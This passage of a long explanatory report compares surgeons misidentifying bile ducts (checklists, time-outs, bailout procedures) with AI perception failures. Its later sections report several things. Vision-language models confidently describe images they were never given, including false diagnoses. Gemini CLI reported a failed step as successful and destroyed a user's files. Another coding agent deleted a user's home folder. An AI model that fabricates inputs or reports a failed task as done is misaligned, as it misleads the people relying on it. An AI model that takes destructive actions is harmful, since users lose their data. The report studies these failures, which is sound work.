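A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded 25.6% of the operations that were supposed to include the checklist because teams did not follow it. Nobody recorded why the teams had not complied. If they skipped it mostly when a patient was deteriorating or the day was running late, excluding those operations would make the checklist look better than it was. Analyzing every patient in the assigned group would show more fairly what a hospital gains by introducing the checklist.

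Observational studies elsewhere add little certainty. In *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 Ethiopian health facilities, checklist use was associated with fewer deaths around the time of surgery but not significantly associated with wound infections. Facilities that use checklists may also have better equipment and more staff. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* rates several of the studies it reviews as having a high or unclear risk of bias.

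The checklist probably reduces some complications where teams use it, though by less than the 2009 study suggested. But these trials are too small to show whether it prevents misidentification. Even at the highest estimate, 4.5 wrong-site operations per 10,000, we would expect only about two among the 4,475 Norwegian patients. At the lowest estimate, there would usually be none. Any benefit in these trials must therefore come almost entirely from other checklist items, such as antibiotics, or from better teamwork.

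### A check or a record of a check

Staff can complete a time-out form without having done the checks correctly. The Universal Protocol requires hospitals to document each time-out but lets them decide how, so the record may be a single tick. James Bagian, a former head of patient safety for the veterans' hospitals, told O'Reilly that staff who had done the checks wrongly would often pass a lie-detector test, because they believed they had done them correctly. A surgeon makes the same false confirmation when sincerely recording a critical view that the video does not show.

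Bagian also said that he knew of no wrong operation after a team had followed the procedures correctly. This claim is hard to test, because a wrong operation is a reason to conclude that the team checked badly. Stahel mentions cases in which surgeons amputated the wrong limb even after the team held the time-out. The surgeons saw no mark on the limb and assumed that the mark had rubbed off.

That surgeon explained away a missing mark much as other surgeons explain away a second duct. A mark protects the patient only if the team stops the operation when it is missing. This is one reason for the rule that the mark must survive cleaning and draping. If marks often washed off, surgeons would learn to ignore an unmarked limb.

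The Strasbourg operation notes show how little an audit of paperwork might reveal. Before the talk, 97% of the notes recorded that the surgeon had identified the cystic duct and artery, but reviewers could see two and only two structures entering the gallbladder in 54% of the videos. After the talk, the figure for the videos rose to 72%, while the figure for the notes stayed at 97%.

At the pause, the surgeons had to point at the tissue and describe it, so the assistant could see whether fat still covered the triangle. This was harder to fake than a yes to a question such as "Critical view achieved?" Nobody has compared the two ways of asking, and the talking may have mattered more than the pointing.

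A check also has to come after the evidence is available and before the error it is meant to prevent. The surgeon can't show the critical view at the start of the operation, when fat still hides the ducts. An anaesthetist's injection needs its own check. The protocol requires a new time-out when a different person begins a second procedure on the same patient.

If no one is responsible for starting the check, everyone can assume that someone else has done it. The Universal Protocol gives this job to a designated team member and requires the person performing the procedure to take part. O'Reilly reports that in some places the surgeon was not in the room during the time-out. The rest of the team could then agree without learning what the surgeon was about to do.

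Attention fades with repetition even when the whole team is there. Stahel says he stops about one time-out in ten, tells his colleagues they aren't paying attention and starts again, and that everyone listens the second time. This is his personal experience, and nobody seems to have tested it. Hospitals that reported wrong surgeries to the Joint Commission in 2024 named about twelve contributing factors per case. A missing or incomplete time-out made up 10% of all the factors named, but we can't tell from this what share of the cases lacked a proper time-out.

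Even an attentive team must feel able to interrupt. After one of Stahel's lectures, a surgeon told him about operating on the wrong leg. The surgeon was most struck that none of the nine staff at the time-out had raised a concern. Some may not have noticed the mistake, but a nurse who does notice has to contradict a surgeon in front of colleagues. Makary argues that nurses and technicians need to feel comfortable speaking up, and that central mandates fail when nothing else changes.

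The surgeon also needs an acceptable alternative to carrying on. In 22 of the 27 bailouts in the second year in Strasbourg, the surgeon switched to working from the far end of the gallbladder towards the ducts. In only two did the surgeon convert to open surgery or abandon the operation. If the only choices had been to cut or to send the patient home without removing the gallbladder, more surgeons might have convinced themselves that the view was good enough.

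## How do surgeons decide to stop, change the operation or call for help?

A surgeon who can't reach the critical view of safety can look for better evidence, ask a colleague or do a smaller operation. Surgeons have no agreed rule for when to take any of these steps. The choice varies between hospitals and depends heavily on whether the surgeon senses that something is wrong, and surgeons who cut the wrong duct rarely sense it.

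Strasberg later described an "inflection point", the moment when inflammation or distorted anatomy makes it impossible to identify the ducts safely. Rauf, Echevarria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* that the surgeon should then stop trying to complete the standard operation and choose a bailout option.

### What each option protects against

| Option | Protects against | What can still go wrong |
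|---|---|---|
| Better exposure, for example by draining a swollen gallbladder | Mistakes caused by a poor view | The surgeon keeps dissecting close to the main duct |
| X-ray, ultrasound or glowing dye | Relying only on how the tissue looks | The surgeon misreads the image |
| A second surgeon | Fixation on one interpretation | The colleague accepts the first surgeon's account |
| Opening the abdomen | Bleeding and poor access | The surgeon still has the wrong duct in mind |
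| Removing part of the gallbladder | Cutting a duct or artery in a scarred triangle | Bile leaks, or stones form in what remains |
| Draining the gallbladder or ending the operation | Injury during a dissection that has become impossible | The patient usually needs another operation |

In a subtotal cholecystectomy, the surgeon cuts through the gallbladder itself, takes out the stones and leaves the part nearest the ducts. The surgeon can close this remnant, which creates a small pouch where new stones may form, or leave it open, which makes a bile leak more likely. Either way, the surgeon no longer has to decide which tube is the cystic duct, so being wrong about it does much less harm.

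Brunt and colleagues suggest partial removal when neither the critical view nor imaging makes the anatomy clear. They base this on expert opinion because they found no study that properly compared partial removal with the alternatives.

Surgeons can also start at the far end of the gallbladder and work towards the ducts, as most who bailed out in Strasbourg did. Rauf and colleagues cite a Swedish series of 1,745 operations with injury rates of 0.07% for this approach and 0.9% for the usual one. In a series this small, those percentages can represent only a few injuries. But severe scarring destroys the layer the surgeon is trying to follow, and the dissection can then stray into the large vessels entering the liver.

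Surgeons rarely end the operation with the gallbladder still in place. Rauf and colleagues describe a 19-year series of 757 operations in which surgeons drained the gallbladder with a needle in 5.3% of cases. A later removal succeeded in 72.5% of those. *The Intraoperative Difficulty Spectrum of Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports that one of 442 operations ended with a drainage tube, and surgeons removed that patient's gallbladder eight weeks later.

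### Which way out surgeons take

Ceresoli, Graziano and colleagues (2026), in *Risk factors and outcomes of bailout procedures during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, collected 1,805 operations for acute cholecystitis from 22 hospitals in northern Italy. Surgeons bailed out of 176 (9.8%):

- In 85, they opened the abdomen and removed the whole gallbladder.
- In 68, they removed part of it laparoscopically.
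- In 23, they opened the abdomen and removed part of it.

Failure to reach the critical view was the reason in 54% of cases, followed by adhesions (internal scar tissue) in 30% and bleeding in 6%.

The hospital made a large difference. For two similar patients at two randomly chosen hospitals, the odds of a bailout would typically be 2.4 times as high at one as at the other, roughly the difference between a 7% and a 15% chance. Surgeons also chose a bailout in 16% of operations at night, compared with 7% in the morning. The night patients may have been sicker, but Ceresoli and colleagues think surgeons also become more cautious when fewer senior colleagues are available.

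*Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study of 41 patients at a hospital in Bhopal, none of whom had acute inflammation at the time. In six patients, the surgeon failed to reach the critical view and removed only part of the gallbladder, four times laparoscopically. A seventh patient had a partial removal even though the surgeon had reached the view, because an unusual bile duct drained into the gallbladder near its neck. Two of the seven had minor bile leaks that stopped without further procedures.

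Surgeons at a Jordanian university hospital completed the standard operation even when they knew the check had failed. According to *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety*, they recorded a failure to reach the view in 47 of 150 operations, but removed the whole gallbladder every time and never opened the abdomen or X-rayed the ducts. No patient had a bile duct injury, though 47 operations without one are compatible with a true risk of up to about 6%. The surgeons may have identified the ducts in some other way.

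### Why opening the abdomen may not correct the mistake

Conversion to open surgery gives the surgeon better access, but it doesn't by itself correct a mistake about which tube is the cystic duct. Most of the surgeons who converted in Way and colleagues' series still missed the injury. Rauf and colleagues call conversion a change of access and not a bailout in itself, because the surgeon still has to choose what to do next.

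The operation a surgeon switches to can be worse than the one originally planned. Brunt and colleagues cite eight devastating injuries to bile ducts and blood vessels in patients with severe inflammation. Each happened after the surgeon converted to open surgery and started dissecting from the far end of the gallbladder. Conversion may also commit younger surgeons to a difficult operation they have seldom done.

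Surgeons in the Italian study injured the main bile duct in five of the 85 patients (5.9%) who had the whole gallbladder removed after conversion. They injured it in one of the 91 patients who had part of the gallbladder removed, and in 0.3% of the 1,629 patients in whom they completed the standard operation.

These figures don't show that conversion causes injuries. Surgeons convert in the hardest cases, and Ceresoli and colleagues point out that some converted because they had already injured the duct. But surgeons gave an injury or bile leak as their reason in only two operations, so earlier injury may not account for all five. Brunt and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of conversion, found none that could show whether it prevents injury, and made no recommendation.

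### The price of leaving part of the gallbladder

Partial removal causes problems of its own. van Dijk, Donkervoort and colleagues, in *Short- and Long-Term Outcomes after a Reconstituting and Fenestrating Subtotal Cholecystectomy*, studied Dutch patients who had part of the gallbladder removed. Brunt and colleagues report how a subgroup of them compared with 152 patients who had the whole gallbladder removed after conversion:

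| | Partial removal | Full removal after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Leak from the cystic duct | 13% | 2% |
| Recurrent biliary events, such as new trouble from stones | 15% | 3% |
| Readmission | 18% | 8% |
| Further intervention | 34% | 18% |
| Wound infection | 6% | 17% |
| Median hospital stay | 4 days | 5 days |
| Bile duct injury | 1 patient | 1 patient |

One injury in each group is too few to show which operation is safer for the bile duct. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* recommends partial removal as the only bailout that avoids both bile duct injury and a second operation. That seems optimistic given the Dutch results, although many of the later interventions are probably minor. *Suture Versus Non-Suture Closure of the Cystic Duct Orifice* cites pooled results in which 16.2% of patients needed an endoscopic procedure after partial removal and 6.3% needed another operation.

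The comparison is also biased against partial removal because of confounding by indication, where the reason for choosing a treatment also affects the outcome. Surgeons leave part of the gallbladder behind when they cannot make out the ducts, and remove all of it after conversion when they believe they have found the ducts. The partial group therefore probably had worse inflammation, which could cause more complications.

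An American study shows how much the choice of patients can affect the results. After partial removal, 11.9% of patients were readmitted and 0.82% died, compared with 7.0% and 0.28% after full laparoscopic removal. But the partial group was older, sicker and more often male, and a comparison of similar patients found no difference in either outcome. The study included only 487 partial removals, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and its records did not show how scarred the triangle was.

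Rauf and colleagues cite leak rates of 16% when surgeons left the cystic duct open and 5.6% when they closed it. Confounding can't explain all the leaks, because an open duct lets bile escape.

Limited evidence suggests that partial removal of the gallbladder prevents injuries. The *2020 World Society of Emergency Surgery updated guidelines* (2020) describe a study of very difficult gallbladders with four bile duct injuries in 105 full removals and none in 46 partial ones. Brunt and colleagues cite a non-randomised trial with two injuries in 60 full removals and none in 65 partial ones. If the two operations were equally safe, all six injuries would occur in the full-removal groups about one time in 20.

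Ramírez-Giraldo, Conde Monroy and colleagues (2024), in *Subtotal laparoscopic cholecystectomy versus conversion to open as a bailout procedure*, directly compared the two main bailout procedures, partial removal of the gallbladder and conversion to open surgery, in 675 patients in Bogotá. According to Rauf and colleagues, partial removal led to fewer bile duct injuries, less bleeding and fewer wound infections than conversion, but more bile leaks. Surgeons chose the procedure in each case, so the groups may again have differed from the start.

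### When experts slow down

Before stopping, changing the operation or calling for help, a surgeon must interrupt a routine. For *‘Slowing Down When You Should’*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties about the switch from automatic to effortful work. Surgeons plan some of these switches before the operation, because a particular step is dangerous or a scan shows something abnormal. At other times they react to a surprise, such as a tumour stuck to the tissue around it.

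For a companion paper, *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton and Regehr, 2010), the researchers also watched five liver and bile duct surgeons during 29 operations. Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) summarises what they saw. Surgeons sometimes made only subtle adjustments or dropped out of a conversation to concentrate, and sometimes told others to remove a distraction. At the extreme, they stopped operating to look at the patient's scans or ask a colleague. "Slowing down" refers to the surgeon's attention, so the hands may keep moving at the same speed.

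Most of the surgeons disliked the suggestion that they ever worked on autopilot. They felt they always monitored the situation to some extent, but they also recognised a state of "drifting" in which this monitoring lapses.

Leung and Moulton (2010), in *CONTEXTUALIZING THE USE OF HEURISTICS AND BIASES*, asked surgeons why they sometimes fail to slow down. Time pressure, distractions and fatigue leave surgeons with less attention, so they rely on mental shortcuts. Ego, overconfidence and social pressure can also contribute to confirmation bias when surgeons encounter something surprising. These findings were preliminary and came from interviews, and surgeons may not know why they missed something.

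The research describes expert judgement but does not show that it prevents injuries. Moulton and Regehr chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgement and did not compare them with others. Surgeons also have to notice a surprise before they can slow down in response to it. A surgeon who has neatly freed the common bile duct may see nothing unusual, whereas a planned stop before clipping happens whether or not the surgeon notices a problem.

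Experts don't always agree on what should worry them, either. St-Martin, a researcher in Moulton's group, showed videos of gallbladder operations to ten surgeons who had each done more than 250 such operations and asked them to think aloud. They agreed closely about some moments of concern but varied considerably overall. If the same video alarms one expert and not another, the rule "stop when you are worried" will lead them to different decisions in the same operation.

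### Does a second surgeon change the decision?

Brunt and colleagues suggest that surgeons should readily call another surgeon when an operation is difficult or the anatomy is uncertain. Their main evidence is a study of 53,632 operations, in which surgeons with about 21 years in practice had an injury rate of 0.14%, compared with 0.47% for those with about six years. The study shows a benefit of experience, but it doesn't show that an inexperienced surgeon gets the same benefit by calling an experienced one.

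The guideline makes no recommendation on having two surgeons throughout the operation. Brunt and colleagues found only one study on the question and excluded it because it did not measure injuries or any proxy for them. They still consider a second surgeon's advice "often very helpful" when the dissection has stalled.

Rauf and colleagues write that consulting a colleague can prevent misidentification in nearly a fifth of difficult cases, but they take this figure from earlier work and don't describe how anyone established that an error would otherwise have occurred. Notable Grand Rounds (2025), a surgical lecture, calls the literature sparse and cites a study in which 61% of consultations required the colleague to take part in the operation. A suspected injury was among the most common reasons for calling, so in some cases the help came after the damage. A better study would record the first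 surgeon's plan before the colleague arrived, then count how often the plan changed and how often the change was right.

A colleague who names the structures before hearing the first surgeon's opinion would provide more independent evidence than one who is asked to agree. Nobody seems to have tested this during gallbladder surgery, though.

Surgeons may hesitate to call for help. For *The call, the save, and the threat*, Novick, Lingard and Cristancho (2015) interviewed 14 consultants about asking for help and described a culture that has traditionally valued independence, decisiveness and confidence. *ETHICS Intraoperative Consult*, guidance from SAGES, an American society of endoscopic surgeons, makes clear that a surgeon is always entitled to ask.

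Surgeons have a stronger reason to hand over once an injury has happened. Brunt and colleagues strongly recommend referring the patient to a specialist, partly because in one series the first repair succeeded in 90.5% of patients when a specialist did it and 20.9% when the original surgeon did. The gap is exaggerated, because patients whose first repair worked had no reason to go to the specialist centre.

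### What makes a stopping rule usable

A stopping rule needs a trigger that other people in the room can see. Kumar and colleagues describe such a rule. When the first attempt at the critical view failed, the surgeon drained the gallbladder, moved any stuck stone, improved the exposure, paused and tried again. The view had to score at least five out of six, and the surgeon discussed it with a senior fellow before declaring it achieved. If the second attempt failed, the surgeon stopped trying to get the view.

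Under this rule, a surgeon stops the standard operation if evidence is missing, even without a sign of danger. However, the same surgeon did all 41 operations and scored the view in each, so the rule still needs testing with surgeons who are less committed to it.

Ceresoli and colleagues want hospitals to adopt anatomical checklists and difficulty scales, and mention a time limit on unsuccessful dissection as another possible trigger. A time limit is easy to check, but it would not stop a surgeon who quickly frees the wrong duct when the gallbladder has little inflammation.

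The safe alternative also has to be one the team can carry out that day. A rule to call a colleague is useless in a rural hospital with only one surgeon, and a rule to convert to open surgery is risky for a surgeon with little experience of it. Such a surgeon could learn to remove part of the gallbladder, or drain it and refer the patient elsewhere. The team has to agree on the alternative before the operation, when nobody is under pressure to finish.

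Finally, surgeons must be able to stop without being penalised for it. Suppose carrying on would injure the main duct in three of every 100 very difficult operations. A surgeon who chose partial removal in all 100 might prevent those three injuries, but nobody could tell which patients had been spared. If the Dutch difference came entirely from the procedure, about 16 more of the 100 would need a further intervention, and each would appear in the surgeon's record. A hospital that judges surgeons by their leaks and readmissions, without allowing for the difficulty of the operations, gives them a reason to carry on.

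## Do AI systems also perceive what they expect?

Some AI systems report what they expect to see instead of what is in front of them. This resembles a surgeon's misidentification, and part of the cause may be similar, since prior knowledge can outweigh visible evidence in both. But AI systems also make mistakes that no surgeon would, such as describing an X-ray that nobody gave them. And in the best-documented accidents involving AI agents, the agent's failure to check or use evidence seems to have mattered more than its expectations.

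### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

A vision-language model accepts pictures and text and replies in text. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested whether five of these models count what a picture shows or recall what such pictures usually show. They changed one detail of familiar subjects, giving dogs and other mammals a fifth leg, adding a fourth stripe to Adidas shoes, and adding or removing a star on flags. They also altered well-known optical illusions so that the textbook answer became wrong, and drew grids of shapes in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

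All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They were right 17% of the time on the altered pictures, and 76% of their answers described the usual version. On altered pictures of animals, they were right only 2% of the time. The 17% average overstates their accuracy because it includes yes-or-no questions about the illusions, where guessing would score 50%. Without those questions, the average is about 11%. People could count the animals' legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

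### Poor eyesight or prior knowledge?

A perfect score on ordinary pictures doesn't show that a model can count, because a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without counting its legs. Wrong answers on the altered pictures don't prove that the model relied on expectation either. Vo and colleagues added exactly one leg to each animal, so a model that counted the legs but missed one would also give the usual number.

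Other checks separate the two explanations better. Resizing the images made little difference. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38% and cut the share of usual answers to 35%, but removing clutter would also help a model with poor vision. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Poor vision can't explain that drop, because the legs and stripes looked the same as before.

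Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier (a linear probe) on the output of the image-processing part of a small open model, to test whether that output contained the number of legs. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for almost every picture. The image-processing output apparently contained the information, but the complete model did not use it.

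This result is not clear-cut. An image generator had added the fifth leg to each five-legged animal, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the leg. The complete model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, so it counts badly even when it has no strong expectation.

An experiment with hints suggests that both explanations are partly right. The researchers showed two of the models labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. With the same hints, o4-mini gave the usual number 13% of the time, down from 97%, but it still could not count the legs, and its accuracy reached only 8%.

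### Newer models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test of 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. Some edits add or remove more than one part, so a model that overlooked a single part would not always arrive at the usual number. Across 16 models, 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question barely changed the results, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture.

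Models were much more likely to give the usual count when a part was missing (64–67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22–36%). Surgeons who misread their X-rays had a similar problem with missing upper ducts. But counting ability also matters, since accuracy fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

Sun, Tu and colleagues made the test harder by reminding the model of the usual fact before asking about the picture (*Seeing What Is Actually There*, 2026). Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested some newer models on 128 questions from Vo and colleagues' test (*BaseRSI*, 2026).

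| Who answered | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models from 2025, average | 100% | 17% | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | – | 31% | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5, reminded of the usual fact | 78% | 47% | Sun and colleagues |
| 16 models, average | 92% | 50% | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 48% | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| People, majority of 25 | 99% | 98% | Alzahrani and colleagues |
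| GPT-6 Luna | – | 51% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 63% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 75% | Zhang and colleagues |

The tests use different pictures, so the rows don't form a trend. Even Zhang and colleagues' questions may not be a fair sample of the original ones. Still, a rise from 17% to between 51 and 75% is large enough to suggest real progress, and neither GPT-6 Luna nor Claude Haiku 5.5 is its maker's strongest model. The human figure somewhat overstates individual accuracy, because a majority vote removes individual slips.

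Alzahrani and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Turning it on in four of the models added only about four points, and warning all 16 that some images were altered added about the same.

Image generators also tend to produce the usual version of an object. Vo and colleagues found that one generator often drew an Audi badge with four rings when asked for five. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 36% of the generated pictures with altered counts were usable, compared with 89% of those with altered colours, though some were rejected for being unclear.

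### Describing a picture that isn't there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) reports that leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average when asked about pictures they had not been given. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) reports rates between 57% and 75% for 14 models that had no relevant visual evidence.

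Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real task. Here the model invents the input itself and bases the rest of the conversation on it. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from missing scans and photographs, it reported disease more often than it reported a normal result or a missing image. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive an alarming diagnosis with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

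A correct answer is also weak evidence that a model used the picture. Across six standard tests, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy without the pictures, because the wording of a question often reveals the answer. A small text-only model, trained on the public questions from a chest X-ray test, beat radiologists by an average of more than 10% on the test's unseen questions.

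GPT-5.1 scored lower when researchers told it there was no picture and asked it to guess than when it answered as though there were one. A model's score when asked to guess therefore underestimates how well it can do without the picture. Asadi and colleagues think being told to guess makes the model more conservative.

According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ordinary training never covers how to respond to a blank or unrelated image, which may be why models invent descriptions. After the researchers trained models to decline in such cases, the models stopped inventing descriptions of blank images. They still sometimes answered when given a wrong but similar-looking image, and they began refusing to answer about some valid images.

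### Weighing a picture against an expectation

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, come closest to comparing the mechanism with human perception. They showed four small open models a picture and a passage of text that contradicted each other, such as a photograph of a blue sky with a description of a grey one. They then made the picture blurrier or the text more garbled and measured which answer the model preferred. A simple sum predicted the preference:

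$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here *s* is the model's overall preference for the text's answer, in log-odds. The terms *e*ₜ and *e*ᵥ are the evidence from the text and the picture, and each β is the weight the model gives to the corresponding source. The last term, π₀, is the preference the model would have without evidence from either.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on some combinations of blur and garbling, then tested them on others. The fitted weights accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that followed only the more confident source did worse. Psychologists use similar calculations to describe how people combine sight with hearing or touch, so the models resemble people in more than the outcome, but this doesn't show that brains and models carry out the calculation in the same way.

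A model can take in a picture and still answer wrongly. Suppose it is shown a dog with five legs. Its prior knowledge favours four legs over five by 150 to 1, and the picture favours five by 20 to 1. The combined odds are still 7.5 to 1 for four legs, so the model would answer "four" about 88% of the time. This can be reasonable, because five-legged dogs are so rare. It is a fault if the model extracts too little information from a clear picture or gives that information too little weight.

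A wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these happened. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) adds that a model that agrees with a text may have been likely to give that answer anyway, so researchers should also swap the two conflicting claims. Surgeons may weigh an expected duct against odd-looking tissue in a similar way, but the surgical studies contain no comparable measurements, and operation notes and videotapes can't show whether they do.

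### The folder that was never created

Gemini CLI is a Google coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a self-described "curious product manager", asked it to move his files (Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes the original news report). The agent tried to create a new folder for them. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

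It then moved the files one at a time. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, explains that Windows did not report an error for the missing folder and instead gave every file the same new name, so each one replaced the one before. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the agent overwrote all but one file, and attempts to undo the damage reportedly failed. These accounts rest mainly on Gupta's report.

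Each move seemed to succeed, which fitted the agent's false world model, much as cleaning the common bile duct makes it look more like the cystic duct. But a surgeon has to interpret ambiguous tissue, whereas the agent only had to check whether the folder existed. Nothing suggests that a strong expectation overrode contrary evidence. The agent may have assumed that a command had worked because it had sent it.

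A case from 2026 is closer to misidentification. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while working in Codex, the company's coding agent. The computer stores the location of the user's personal folder under the name HOME. The model tried to make HOME refer to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake, apparently confusing the two because both were supposed to go by that name. Sottiaux says this happened mostly when users had given the agent full access to the computer without the usual protections.

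### The collision that a robotaxi misread

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. A human driver in the next lane had struck her first and thrown her into its path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

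| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the other car suggest a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.8 | She enters its lane, and braking at once would avoid her |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
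| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a fault mode that slows the car |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car's software wrongly registered that something had struck the side of the car and that the road was clear. It was designed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. According to Carrier Management (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car also had the wrong location for the woman and for itself.

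A side camera provided contrary evidence. It showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified them. The car stopped only because its spinning wheel triggered a rule about impaired movement. The software never detected that someone was trapped. Without that rule, Koopman thinks, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The mechanism was probably different from a surgeon's fixation, despite the resemblance. The surgeon in Hugh's case explained each new sign away, whereas the car's software never produced an explanation for the legs. The car's body also blocked part of its laser sensors' view, which contributed to the wrong classification. There was also no reason to expect a side impact.

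Remote staff connected within five seconds and saw that a person had been hit, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. The staff could not have prevented the dragging unless the car had waited for them.

The woman survived with severe injuries. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped but not that it had dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for this reason, according to Cruise. The company then paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior executives resigned (Michigan Public, 2024). It later cut 24% of its workforce.

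### How sure the models are

Vo and colleagues asked two of the models they tested how confident they were in their answers about the altered pictures. Average confidence was 91%, but only 18% of the answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was worse than o4-mini, with 98% confidence and 16% accuracy.

Researchers had chosen these pictures to mislead, so the gap is weak evidence about calibration on ordinary ones. But high average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. If one picture in 100 were altered, a model that got every ordinary picture right and 18% of the altered ones would be right 99% of the time. Its 91% confidence would then look low. Surgeons who have done hundreds of uneventful operations face the same problem when they judge their own reliability.

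Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated. In the more recent tests without pictures, models didn't have to give a percentage, but they still often answered without any evidence and expressed no doubt.

High confidence can also keep a model from checking. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming, and it used them on only 30% of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 25%.

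For agents, the important question is how often they report success when a task has failed. Gemini CLI treated a failed step as a success, but one incident can't show how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would have to compare an agent's reports with the actual state of the computer over many tasks, including tasks in which a command fails without an error message.

### What people can do with a model but not with a surgeon

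A model can answer the same question many times, which no surgeon can do with the same patient. But agreement among those answers, or among copies of the model, is weak evidence that they are right. When Vo and colleagues asked models each question five times, the models gave their most common answer 93% of the time, yet at least one of the five answers was correct for only 27% of the questions.

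Different models also make the same errors. If each model gives the usual count in 77% of its errors, two models that are both wrong will both give that count about 60% of the time (0.77 × 0.77), even if their errors are otherwise unrelated. Alzahrani and colleagues offered four possible answers, so two wrong models would agree only a third of the time if their errors were spread evenly over the three wrong answers.

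Engineers can also give a model another view. Sun and colleagues supplied enlarged sections of the altered pictures. The better of two methods raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 12, but five of the six open models did worse with either method. Surgeons who opened the abdomen for a better view also often missed the injury.

Changing the model itself looks more promising. Zhang and colleagues built a counting procedure and a finer view of the image into Qwen3.8-27B by directly editing its parameters, the numbers set by training. This raised its score on the altered pictures from 75% to 91%. Two standard kinds of further training on the same practice questions raised it only to 76–77%. Surgeons have to learn one by one, but a change to a model can reach every copy at once, along with any new fault it introduces.

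Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity, but its reports about itself may not show what produced its answer. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, the models' explanations cited visual details when there was no picture, so those details can't have been the reason for the answers. A surgeon's account can also be wrong, but the surgeon has looked at the patient.

### Why "illusion" is a poor name for both

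An illusion is something a person experiences. The mistaken surgeon sees a cystic duct, but a model's wrong answer doesn't show that it sees anything, since a model without a picture produces much the same kind of description. The word "illusion" still has some appeal for models because their errors, like the surgeon's, come with no sign of doubt, and just telling a model to look carefully changes little.

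The optical illusions in Vo and colleagues' test suggest a different process. In one of them, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. On the original illusions, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini were right more than 90% of the time. On altered versions, such as one where the circles really were unequal, they were right only 5 to 12% of the time. A viewer fooled by the drawings would have got the originals wrong, so these models seem to have recognised the illusions and repeated the textbook answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the altered versions than on the originals, so this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

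The name also affects which remedy people look for. A model that can't make out a dog's legs needs a better view, but one that recognises the dog and recalls how many legs dogs have needs instructions or internal changes that make it count. Gemini CLI needed to confirm that its folder existed, and the Cruise car needed to stay still until someone had found out what it had hit.

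## Can AI verify the anatomy before the surgeon cuts?

Software can analyze video of an operation and estimate whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety, but it isn't accurate enough for surgeons to rely on when deciding whether it is safe to cut. In a multi-country test published in November 2026, about half of the software's confirmations that the view had been achieved were wrong. Nobody has shown that such software prevents bile duct injuries. So far it has been more useful as a teaching aid after the operation.

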